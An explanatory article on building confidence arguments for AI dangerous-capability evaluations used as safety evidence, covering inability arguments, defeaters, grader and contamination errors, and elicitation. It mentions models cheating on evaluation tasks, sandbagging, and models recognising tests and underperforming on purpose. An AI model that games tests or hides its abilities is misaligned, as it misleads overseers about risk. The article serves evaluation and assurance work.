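# Confidence arguments for AI evaluations used as safety evidence

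## Why a test result needs an argument of its own

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An accompanying confidence argument gives reasons to believe that evidence and the reasoning built on it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice of writing safety cases to a series of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers now write them for railways, nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices. AI developers have begun to make similar arguments about their models, and much of their evidence comes from AI evaluations, in which a tester gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results by a rule.

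A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can strongly influence a decision to release a model. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) ran one of Amazon's language models on Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles. The model solved 10% of them unaided and 15% with guidance. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for unacceptable cyber ability if it lets a non-expert find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools already allow. The team also had security experts try the model on Hack The Box, a platform of practice networks, first with the model working alone and later with a person assisting. The team concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and was safe for public release.

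A reader cannot tell from the 10% score whether better tools or more attempts at each puzzle would have raised it, whether the model held back, whether the scoring program rejected valid solutions, or whether 40 puzzles are a good proxy for an attack on a real company. Krishna and colleagues also give no Cybench score at which they would have judged the threshold crossed.

Testers sometimes doubt their own results. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on some of the tasks. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of its figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model would not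 enable fully automated AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Such judgements can determine which safeguards a model gets. When OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it chose their safeguards based on an assessment that placed the models above its "High" threshold for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but below it for AI self-improvement.

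Reasoning from low scores to safety is called an inability argument, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) define in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* as an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. In a control argument, the system could cause the harm but its operators prevent it, and in a trustworthiness argument, it could but people can rely on it not to. The top claim in the cyber example that Barrett and colleagues study is a yes-or-no statement that deployment "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They point out that whoever has to act on that statement still needs to know how far to believe it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers took the same view of a Google DeepMind safety case. They found it more useful to ask how strongly the test outcomes supported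 the claim of inability than whether the model had passed or failed.

Broken tests also threaten inability arguments in a way they don't threaten ordinary engineering, because the breakage can look like a good result. If the rig jams during a brake test, the brake appears to fail and somebody investigates. But if a tool crashes or a practice server never starts during a hacking evaluation, the model fails the task and that failure counts as evidence of safety, so nobody on the team has an obvious reason to investigate.

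### Separating safety from confidence

Software engineers had to ask when they could trust a test result long before AI developers wrote safety cases. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, a paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues for the 2011 Safety-critical Systems Symposium, lists six ways in which software testing can fail to support a claim in a safety case. This table gives their list on the left and a comparable fault in an AI evaluation on the right.

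| Fault in software testing | Comparable fault in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Test cases that do not capture the safety requirement | Puzzles that leave out skills a real attacker needs |
| Incomplete coverage | No tasks at all in some relevant area, such as moving between machines on a network |
| A faulty oracle (whatever decides if an output is correct) | A scoring program that rejects working attacks |
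| Testers who depart from the procedure | Staff who run fewer attempts than the plan specifies |
| Tests on the wrong version | Tests on an earlier version of the model than the one on release |
| Results corrupted before analysis | Crashed runs that the log records as failures by the model |

The left-hand column omits some of the worst problems in AI evaluation because conventional software does not have them. An AI model's score can depend on how skilfully the prompt is written, the model may have been trained on the test questions, and it may underperform on purpose.

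Faults in testing are unavoidable, and Hawkins and colleagues worried less about them than about where safety engineers discussed them. Engineers usually wrote a single argument that mixed reasons why the system was safe with reasons for trusting those reasons. They included anything that might bear on safety, some of it "just in case", and the arguments grew long and rambling. Necessary steps went missing unnoticed, the link between a claim and an actual hazard got lost, and reviewers struggled to find the weak points.

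Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. He found the Nimrod's safety case full of errors and judged that the aircraft would have survived if the case had been prepared with proper care.

Their remedy was to write two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system, each of which must directly help prevent a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, which are mostly claims about how people produced the evidence. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence, and the confidence argument should make these deficits explicit and address them.

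The Nova report shows what a separate confidence argument would change. In explaining why they chose Hack The Box, Krishna and colleagues mention that its private challenges rule out earlier exposure to the solutions. This reason for confidence in the evidence appears in the middle of a passage about what the model can do. They offer no matching assurance for Cybench, whose puzzles are public. A separate confidence argument would have an entry on prior exposure for each test, and the entry for Cybench would be blank.

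There is little evidence that separation works better. Hawkins and colleagues report only preliminary experience, in which the arguments became clearer and the core safety argument shorter. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends a separate confidence argument, but they object that full separation makes it harder to see both arguments together. They prefer to attach the reasons for confidence to each step of the main argument. Both groups agree that a reader must be able to tell the safety argument from the reasons for confidence in it, and disagree mainly about layout.

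### What needs support

A safety argument contains assertions that its author can easily leave undefended. Hawkins and colleagues sort them into three kinds.

- An asserted inference is a step from some claims to another claim. A typical one runs: if the designers have dealt with each hazard on the list, the system is acceptably safe.
- An asserted context is background that the argument takes as given, such as the hazard list itself. The author is asserting that this is the right list for this system in this setting.
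- An asserted solution is a piece of evidence offered for a claim. Citing stress tests to show that a component can bear its operating forces asserts that those tests are good enough for the purpose.

Each of these places is an assurance claim point, a marked spot in the safety argument that needs a confidence argument. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, the mark is a small black rectangle on the line that joins two elements. The marks are necessary because most safety arguments are inductive. Their premises make the conclusion probable without proving it, so each step needs some reason to think the probability is high enough. Nobody can write a confidence argument for every mark in a large system's safety argument, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest giving priority to the assertions behind the most important reductions in risk.

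Confidence in evidence has two parts, trustworthiness and appropriateness. Evidence is trustworthy if it was produced without flaws, and Hawkins and colleagues compare this to the integrity of evidence in court. Evidence is appropriate if it is relevant to the claim, and even a flawlessly run test can produce irrelevant evidence.

They add that trustworthiness is generally the easier of the two to argue. They do not explain why, but most questions about trustworthiness can be answered from records, such as which version the testers ran, whether they followed the plan, and whether anyone altered the results. Appropriateness depends on how the test relates to the world outside it, which records cannot show. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives an example from software. Even if an automated scan of a program's code works perfectly and finds no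 errors, the program may still have timing errors, a confusing user interface or a mistaken specification, none of which the scan can detect. The scan is therefore weak evidence that the program is reliable.

The Nova cyber assessment has a smaller gap of this sort. Amazon's threshold concerns a non-expert who exploits high-value vulnerabilities, but Krishna and colleagues' conclusion from the Hack The Box trials concerns "moderately skilled actors" and novel vulnerabilities. A model that gives little help to moderately skilled people may well give little to beginners, though beginners also have more to gain. An attacker can also do serious damage with vulnerabilities that are already known. These differences don't make the conclusion wrong, but applying it to Amazon's threshold requires a further argument.

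### What a confidence argument has to show

For each assertion, Hawkins and colleagues want a sceptical reader to believe that there are grounds for it, that its author has identified the remaining deficits, and that those deficits are too small to cause concern.

Grounds usually come from facts about process, such as the quality of the test plan, the tools, or the version-tracking system. The author keeps breaking the claim down until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited item is positive evidence for it.

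METR's short assessment of Nova 2.0 Lite's ability to automate AI research, which Krishna and colleagues print in full, is a small example. METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. It says Amazon also gave it information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, meaning a test setup that fails to bring out what the model can do, and that this information raised its confidence that the results did not badly understate the risk. The information counts as grounds in the sense Hawkins and colleagues intend, but METR does not describe it or list the doubts that remained, so a reader has to trust METR on the rest. Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for the cyber section.

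Identifying deficits is partly a way of finding where there might be evidence against a claim. Hawkins and colleagues describe a deficit as a blind spot, where looking might turn up evidence that supports the claim or contradicts it. In their example, a piece of software must always return a value, but nobody has analysed the paths the program can take, so nobody knows whether one of them is an endless loop. The useful question is how likely the missing analysis would be to find one.

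An author can shrink a deficit by changing the system, its use, the argument or the evidence, but cannot remove every deficit, since there is always another test to run. Hawkins and colleagues offer two grounds for accepting a deficit that remains, and their standard pattern calls for at least one of them. The first is that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist. The second is that the rest of the safety argument is not very sensitive to the deficit, so the case would stand even if the doubt proved correct.

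A single justification may not be enough where a lot is at stake. The likelihood of counter-evidence is an expert's estimate about something nobody has examined, and the expert often works for the developer. Low sensitivity is a stronger justification, provided that the other evidence is independent. Hawkins and colleagues warn that separate lines of argument can share the same underlying deficit. For example, two hacking tests that use the same poorly chosen tools will give similar results, and neither can make up for the other's weakness.

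### The insulin pump

Their worked example is an imaginary insulin pump. Its safety argument supports the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use by addressing each hazard in turn: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the materials. The whole argument takes the pump's design document as context. If the document does not describe the real pump, the argument is about a different device. So there is an assurance claim point at the document, and the confidence argument there has to establish that the document records the design accurately.

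On the trustworthiness side, Hawkins and colleagues pick out two deficits. The commercial word processor used to write the document might have corrupted it, and someone might have supplied the wrong version. They work through the word processor:

- Counter-evidence is unlikely, because there are no field reports of deficiencies in the word processor.
- Sensitivity is low, because engineers test and analyse the pump as built elsewhere in the case, and a mistake in the document would show up as a mismatch with the device.

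For appropriateness, they consider patients who alter their own pumps, which would leave an accurate document describing the wrong device. Again, there are no reports of this happening, and they add that people generally consider these patients responsible. As for sensitivity, the pump's checks of its own consistency would very probably reveal tampering and raise an alarm.

Both cases depend mainly on sensitivity. An absence of reports is informative only if users would have noticed the fault and had somewhere to report it. Users of a widely used word processor probably meet that condition, but patients who tamper with their own pumps may well not. The first half of the reasoning applies poorly to a new AI model, which has no field history when its developer decides whether to release it. The second half applies only where there is another check, like the physical pump here, that does not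 depend on the evidence in doubt.

When Hawkins reworked the example in 2025, he handled the same doubts differently. He answered the doubt about the design document with a confidence argument about the engineers' qualifications and the document's review and version control. He removed the doubt about patients, which the earlier version had accepted, by having the manufacturer test the pumps before release and show that they are tamper-proof.

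### Defeaters

Hawkins and colleagues say what a confidence argument should contain, but an author who believes in the system can still fill in the pattern with reasons that don't challenge that belief. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they invite confirmation bias because authors start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect support for it. One response is to start with reasons for doubt instead.

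Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim. On their account, confidence grows as people identify and eliminate defeaters, and a successful test adds no confidence until someone can name the doubt it removes. A defeater is more specific than an assurance deficit. In the software example, the missing analysis is a deficit, and "the program contains an endless loop" is a defeater.

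They distinguish three kinds of defeater, and illustrate them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion directly. Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety cannot fly.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is really a bat, so the premise is false.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step between them. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a chick, so the premise is true and the conclusion remains in doubt.

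The classification comes from the formal study of argument. In *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken derives the same three categories from the three parts of an argument that one can attack: a conclusion, a premise or an inference.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device whose keypad markings are supposed to be unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. The review might have covered an outdated design, or the logs might be inaccurate, and either problem would undermine the evidence. Even accurate logs would not show that the markings are unambiguous if there were too few trials, or if the users or conditions of use were untypical. These three possibilities are undercutting defeaters. The last two have no answer yet in the example, and Goodenough and colleagues call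 such unanswered doubts residual doubt. One can always think of further doubts, and they advise stopping when no further doubt is credible.

The argument from the Nova score can be challenged in the same ways. If a novice broke into a real company's network with the model's help, that would rebut the claim that the model gives novices no such ability. A scoring program that rejected correct answers would undermine the 10% figure. Even if the 10% were accurate, puzzles that missed the kind of help a novice needs most, such as advice on which target to pick, would undercut the inference from the score to the claim.

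Looking for doubts was more useful than sorting them into kinds when Jarzębowicz and Wardziński reviewed a draft safety case for an infusion pump. The case had more than 600 elements, and they found 127 defeaters. Their reviewer began with a checklist of five defeater types, a finer version of the three above, but soon found it more efficient to search freely. Some doubts were also hard to classify, because what looked like counter-evidence to a claim could, on closer inspection, be a flaw in the inference behind it. When they later grouped the defeaters, the groups resembled the three kinds of assertion that Hawkins and colleagues had marked: inference, context and evidence.

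## Marking where an evaluation-based safety argument needs support

Readers can mark the weak steps in a safety argument only if the steps are written out, and AI developers often leave them unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) writes them out for cyberattacks. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Their template is a general inability argument that a developer can fill in for its own model.

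They use Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a notation in which an argument connects a claim to the subclaims that support it. Most of their arguments are decompositions or substitutions. A decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as splitting a claim about cyber risk into claims about types of attack. A substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as replacing a claim about skill at finding vulnerabilities with one about a score on a test of that skill. A side-claim states what must hold for the split or replacement to be legitimate.

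One branch of the template runs from the overall claim to a test score:

1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model creates no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks, meaning attacks that resemble known ones.
3. The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
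4. A non-expert with the model cannot reach an apprentice's score on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks.
5. This holds in a particular test setup, such as an automated run that a person oversees.
6. In that setup, the model scored below the apprentice's level.

A test log can settle the last claim, but the release decision depends on the first. The next table lists the assurance claim points between them, the claim the author must make at each, and the support that Goemans and colleagues suggest.

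| Place on the branch | Claim the author owes | Suggested support |
|---|---|---|
| Background to claim 1 | The argument describes the real release and uses the right level of acceptable risk | None: the developer specifies the release, and someone else sets the level |
| Claim 1 to claim 2 | Conventional and novel attacks cover every attack | None, since the two are opposites |
| Claim 2 to claim 3 | The chosen attack scenarios include the easiest routes to unacceptable harm | Risk modelling by authoritative third parties, or outside checks of the developer's own |
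| Claim 3 to claim 4 | A model that stays below the threshold on these tasks poses no concern in the scenario | Experiments that measure how people score, expert estimates, tests of how well results generalise |
| Claim 4 to claim 5 | The setups cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert input |
| Claim 5 to claim 6 | The testers drew out as much ability as the scenario requires | Elicitation records, independent review of transcripts, extra training on the tasks |
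| Claim 6 to the test log | Neither the run nor its interpretation contains a material error | Independent reviews or secondary analyses |

In Hawkins and colleagues' terms, the first row is an asserted context, the last is an asserted solution, and the rest are asserted inferences.

Goemans and colleagues point out that an openly released model needs a more far-sighted argument than one that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded copies. They also use a qualitative level of acceptable risk because they think nobody can yet reliably link test scores to a numerical level.

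The step to attack scenarios assumes that tasks people find hard are also hard for models. Goemans and colleagues advise testing the scenarios that demand the least skill, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But if a model failed at simple break-ins and wrote excellent malware, testing only the easiest scenario would make it seem safer than it is.

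Goemans and colleagues leave some side-claims as assumptions without evidence. This is harmless for the claim that attacks are either conventional or novel, which is true by definition. They also assume that suitable tasks and a suitable threshold are enough to make a test suitable. But one of their own doubts is that skills interact, so adding up scores on separate tasks may miss what a model can do by combining them. Finally, they assume that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test would fail to bring out a model's abilities. A practice server that never starts would also hide those abilities, and only the general check for errors in the last row might catch it.

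The template has no separate claims for contamination or grader error. Grader error falls under a general check, and contamination has no obvious place.

### An invented evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public. It tests the model on 60 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters called the flag. A program checks the string. The model solves 6 tasks, or 10%. The developer's rule treats any score under 20%, meaning fewer than 12 tasks solved, as inability.

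The developer's safety argument has three parts:

- **Safety claim:** the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, so releasing it creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Supporting claim:** the model solves fewer than 20% of the 60 tasks.
- **Evidence:** the test log, which records 6 solved tasks.

This is much shorter than the template's branch because the developer has skipped the steps between the safety claim and the score. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, whether or not they stated them.

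The confidence argument starts as a set of claims the developer has not yet defended. Four of them matter most for a test like this one.

| Entry | Claim the developer owes |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | The testers got at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the safety claim could |
| Contamination | If the model saw the tasks or their solutions in training, this does not make the result look safer than it should |
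| Grader | The scoring program was accurate enough that the true number of solved tasks is below 12 |
| Proxy tasks | A model that solves fewer than 12 of these tasks cannot give a non-expert the skill of an apprentice |

Following Hawkins and colleagues' pattern, each entry has three blanks: the grounds for the claim, the doubts the author has found, and the reason any remaining doubt is acceptable. The developer has a score but has not yet filled in any of the twelve blanks.

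The contamination and grader entries are mostly about trustworthiness, and the proxy entry is about appropriateness. Elicitation is about both, because badly written prompts are a flaw in how the testers produced the score, and even well-written prompts may not match what the relevant attackers would do.

The distance between the model's 10% score and the 20% threshold also matters. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary of its template, the AI Security Institute advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Doubts about the tasks, the threshold and sandbagging matter more when scores are close to it. In the invented case, the conclusion would change if six of the 54 failures in the log had been recorded wrongly. If the model had solved none of the tasks, it would have taken 12 such mistakes by the scoring program.

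### Which way each error pushes

The table labels an error "dangerous" if it makes a model look safer than it is, and "cautious" if it makes the model look less safe. An author with limited time should look for the dangerous errors. Which errors are dangerous depends on what the test measures. A capability test measures what a model can do, so in an inability argument a low score supports safety, and errors that lower the score are dangerous. A test of safe behaviour measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, so a high score supports safety, and errors that raise the score are dangerous.

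| Fault | Capability test, for an inability claim | Test of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Dangerous: the score is too low | Dangerous: mild prompts fail to provoke bad behaviour |
| Model adapts its behaviour because it recognises a test | Dangerous: it underperforms on purpose | Dangerous: it behaves better than it would in use |
| Contamination | Usually cautious: the model remembers answers it could not have worked out | Dangerous: the model has learned the approved responses |
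| Grader misses what it should count | Dangerous: valid solutions count as failures | Dangerous: bad behaviour goes unnoticed |
| Grader counts what it should not | Cautious: failed attempts count as solutions | Cautious: harmless responses count as bad |
| Proxy tasks are harder than the real activity, or less tempting | Dangerous: the model fails the test but could cause the harm | Dangerous: the model resists the test but might not resist the real temptation |
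| Proxy tasks are easier than the real activity, or more tempting | Cautious: the model passes the test but could not cause the harm | Cautious: the model gives in to the test but would behave in use |
| A crashed run counts as a result | Dangerous: it counts as a failure | Dangerous: it counts as good behaviour |

Most faults in the capability column are dangerous because a low score can have many causes besides inability. Grader and proxy errors can raise or lower a score, so an author has to measure them and can't assume they make the result conservative.

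The columns differ only in the contamination row. This may explain why a template for inability arguments can omit a claim about contamination, but a developer who reused the template for a test of honesty or refusal would need to add one.

Contamination can cause even an inability argument to understate risk. A model that has seen a test in training may recognise it, which is a first step towards underperforming on purpose. Contamination can also distort the threshold. Suppose the developer chose 20% because an older model, which everyone considers harmless, scored 20%. If the older model had memorised some of the answers, its real ability was below 20%, and the threshold is too high for a new model that has memorised nothing.

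Correcting an error moves the score the opposite way. If the invented model had solved 14 tasks and the developer had discarded 3 as memorised, the corrected score of 11 would meet the rule. Discarding them might be right, but the safety claim would then depend entirely on the evidence that those three solutions came from memory. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol similarly depended on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

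### Where a list of attributes could come from

Hawkins and colleagues' pattern for evidence leaves two lists for the author to complete, "attributes of trustworthiness" and "attributes of appropriateness". In established engineering, authors can draw on long practice to complete them. AI evaluation has no settled list, but there are several places to start.

The most authoritative is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. The text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy. Companies that sign the Code promise to run evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, which has three components:

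- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible within the test and free from methodological flaws. Testers can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, close inspection of transcripts, checks for bias in human grading, and measures that keep test data out of training.
- External validity means that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Testers can show it by documenting the test environment, the ways it differs from the real setting, and how varied it is.
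- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other people can check them. Successful repetition by an independent party is one way to show it.

Internal validity corresponds closely to trustworthiness, and external validity to appropriateness. Reproducibility mostly checks trustworthiness, because another team can reproduce an irrelevant test.

The Code treats elicitation separately. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and the tools the model is likely to have in use. This is stricter than the template. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for scenarios with unsophisticated attackers, and in 2024 they thought models at the time were very unlikely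 to be capable of sandbagging. Under the Code, the invented developer could not justify limited elicitation by saying that its safety claim concerns only non-experts.

The terms apply to the evaluations in a full risk assessment, which a signatory must carry out before it puts a model on the market. Signatories may run lighter tests at other points without meeting these terms. Signatories must also give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, and the teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question.

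Signing *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page for the Code, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show this by other means.

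The duties behind the Code are binding and began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and can do so for existing ones from August 2027, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a Portuguese trade agency's copy of a Commission notice. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists those separately from the rules for general-purpose models.

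An author who needs more detail than the Code's glossary gives can turn to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which compiles practices for the same three components and sorts them into design, implementation, execution and documentation stages. It includes suggestions for benchmarks and for human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

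Reporting standards are another source, because a list of what testers should disclose is close to a list of what could have gone wrong. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice for *Evaluation Cards* and drew up a reporting framework that follows a test from design to publication. Items to settle before a run include how testers validate the scoring, which tasks they hold back, and how they handle contamination and models that recognise a test. Reuel and colleagues say that STREAM, an earlier standard, covers part of what such a framework needs but lacks a common format for data from individual runs.

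They also measured how much evaluators publish, using about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

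These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, so tests of dangerous abilities could be better or worse. Still, they suggest that an outsider trying to fill in the invented developer's twelve blanks from public documents would usually fail.

Reporting standards have two limits as a source of attributes. First, an author can meet a standard by disclosing a bad practice, for instance by reporting truthfully that the model had a single attempt at each task. A confidence argument also has to explain why one attempt was enough. Second, Reuel and colleagues leave process decisions, including pilot runs and changes made during a test, out of their cards because evaluators rarely publish them. Some of the most serious doubts about elicitation concern those decisions. If the invented developer's staff stopped improving their prompts as soon as the score looked comfortably low, a reader could not tell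 from the final settings.

### Evidence with no argument attached

A developer could collect evidence for every attribute on such a list and still not explain how it supports the safety claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find this fault in safety cases for advanced AI, which they say place evidence directly under a claim with no argument connecting the two. They are from the University of York, where much of the work on safety arguments originated, and think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method.

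Their example is one claim from Goemans and colleagues' template, that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues support it with evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can take the model offline quickly.

Writing out the missing argument shows that the evidence would support a claim that the developer will notice novel attacks and limit the damage, which is weaker than a claim that the model poses no risk of them. The weaker claim also requires the developer to act in time. Goemans and colleagues themselves raise the concerns that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

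One claim is a narrow basis for criticizing a whole field, though the same thing happens elsewhere in the template. On the branch above, for example, expert input supports the choice of test setups, with no stated reason why that input is enough. But most of the steps between claims have arguments, and many have side-claims.

Drawing evidence directly under a claim is also normal in Goal Structuring Notation. Hawkins and colleagues do so in their diagrams, as do Feakins and colleagues in the case study that closes their paper. The extra box matters less than the reason the evidence supports the claim. An assurance claim point on the line between claim and evidence would meet the objection, provided that somebody writes the accompanying confidence argument.

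Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism that affects inability arguments more. They say that AI safety cases mostly rely on testing a finished model and inferring safety from the failure to find problems. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue from the decisions they made throughout design to reduce the chance of harm, and testing is only one part of their case. Feakins and colleagues suggest that for AI, such decisions could include changes to training that limit dangerous abilities.

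The invented developer's safety argument has no support except the test, so every doubt about the test is also a doubt about the safety claim. If the developer could also show that it had removed detailed hacking material from the training data, the two pieces of evidence would have different weaknesses, and a faulty scoring program would do less damage to the case.

### One argument or two

Hawkins and colleagues would put these doubts in a separate confidence argument, while Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby put them in the main argument, using a method called Assurance 2.0. Their goal, set out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), is a justification so well supported that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

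They want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. They object that every inductive step "harbors an anonymous doubt", meaning that somebody suspects the supporting claims are not quite enough, but the argument does not record what is missing. They propose stating the missing part as a side-claim.

In the invented case, let P be the conclusion that the model cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level, and let Q be the supporting claim that the model can solve fewer than 12 of the 60 tasks. Q makes P more likely but does not entail it. Now add the side-claim S, that no model able to solve fewer than 12 of these tasks can raise a non-expert to that level. The step becomes

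S → (Q → P), which is equivalent to (S ∧ Q) → P.

The second form shows that S has the same logical standing as Q. If either is false, the argument gives no support to the conclusion. This is a good reason to keep S in the same document as the main argument, which is incomplete without it. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński make a practical version of this point when they object that separating the two arguments makes them harder to see together.

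The deductive form shows precisely what is in doubt, but it doesn't make S any easier to establish. S is a claim about every model that scores below the line, and the evidence for it will consist of expert judgement and a few experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of such an argument are only reasonable or plausible, and that the conclusion can be no better.

Assurance 2.0 also lets an author record unresolved doubts. The author can attach a defeater to a step, or add an unsupported claim to mark something that may be missing. If the doubt proves justified, the author repairs the argument. If it proves mistaken, the author can keep the defeater with the reasons for rejecting it, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how it was answered. The software that Bloomfield and Rushby helped to develop can show or hide this material.

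Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument keeps each one shorter, which addresses Hawkins and colleagues' complaint about long, rambling arguments. It also lets a certifying official assess separately whether the system is safe if the evidence is sound and whether the evidence is sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby also worry about size and move a good deal of material out of the main argument. In one of their examples, a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Including all the statistics on young men's driving would make the argument overwhelming, so they would have experts develop that material separately and have the argument refer to it. They treat the origin of evidence the same way, bundling test results with details of the test suite, the scoring method and the software versions.

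Under either method, the hypothetical developer would therefore keep both the test records and the research on whether capture-the-flag tasks predict real attacks outside the main argument. Under Assurance 2.0, S itself would stay in the main argument.

A safety argument can combine these methods. Version 3 of the SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which defines Goal Structuring Notation, added both claim points and a way to draw challenges within an argument. For AI evaluations, it is sensible to state each side-claim in the safety argument and keep its support in a linked confidence argument.

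The separate design is useful because the parts change at different speeds. If a developer uses the same 60 tasks for several models, the support for the proxy tasks can carry over, while each new model needs fresh evidence on elicitation and contamination. The design can also extend beyond release. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* adds marks for places where safety depends on how people operate a system, and Goemans and colleagues' promises to monitor for novel attacks would fit there.

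Either design fails if authors record doubts badly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that authors record these doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently and often leave out why they raised or dismissed one. It proposes a standard card for each defeater. The card describes the doubt, how someone found it, when and in which version, who raised it and their expertise, where in the system it applies, and why it matters. It also records how the authors dealt with the doubt, any remaining risk, and the events that should reopen the question.

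A card for the invented developer's grader might record the concern that the scoring program may reject correct flags in an unexpected format. It would list the person who raised the concern and the version of the program, and the space for the developer's response would be empty. The developer should reopen the card whenever it changes the scoring program or tests a model that formats its answers differently.

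Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users. A large number of cards also would not prove that an author had looked hard for problems. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that authors can inflate the number of resolved defeaters by adding trivial variations, so they prefer to judge the search method and how diligently authors applied it.

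## Showing that the model's abilities were fully drawn out

The hypothetical developer's elicitation entry claims that the testers got at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, but the test log cannot settle whether this is true. Barring cheating and remembered answers, a solved task shows that the model has the ability, while a failed task shows only that it failed with the prompt, tools and time the testers gave it. A low score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and arguing that the model lacks an ability requires an upper bound.

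*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill, would make it do so. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French dictionary. Testers see only the capabilities a model exhibits and cannot try every reasonable prompt, so it is hard to show that a model does not possess a capability.

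Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it naive to infer that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model because its developer could not do so in testing. A bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer. When DeepMind tests its safeguards, it compensates by giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

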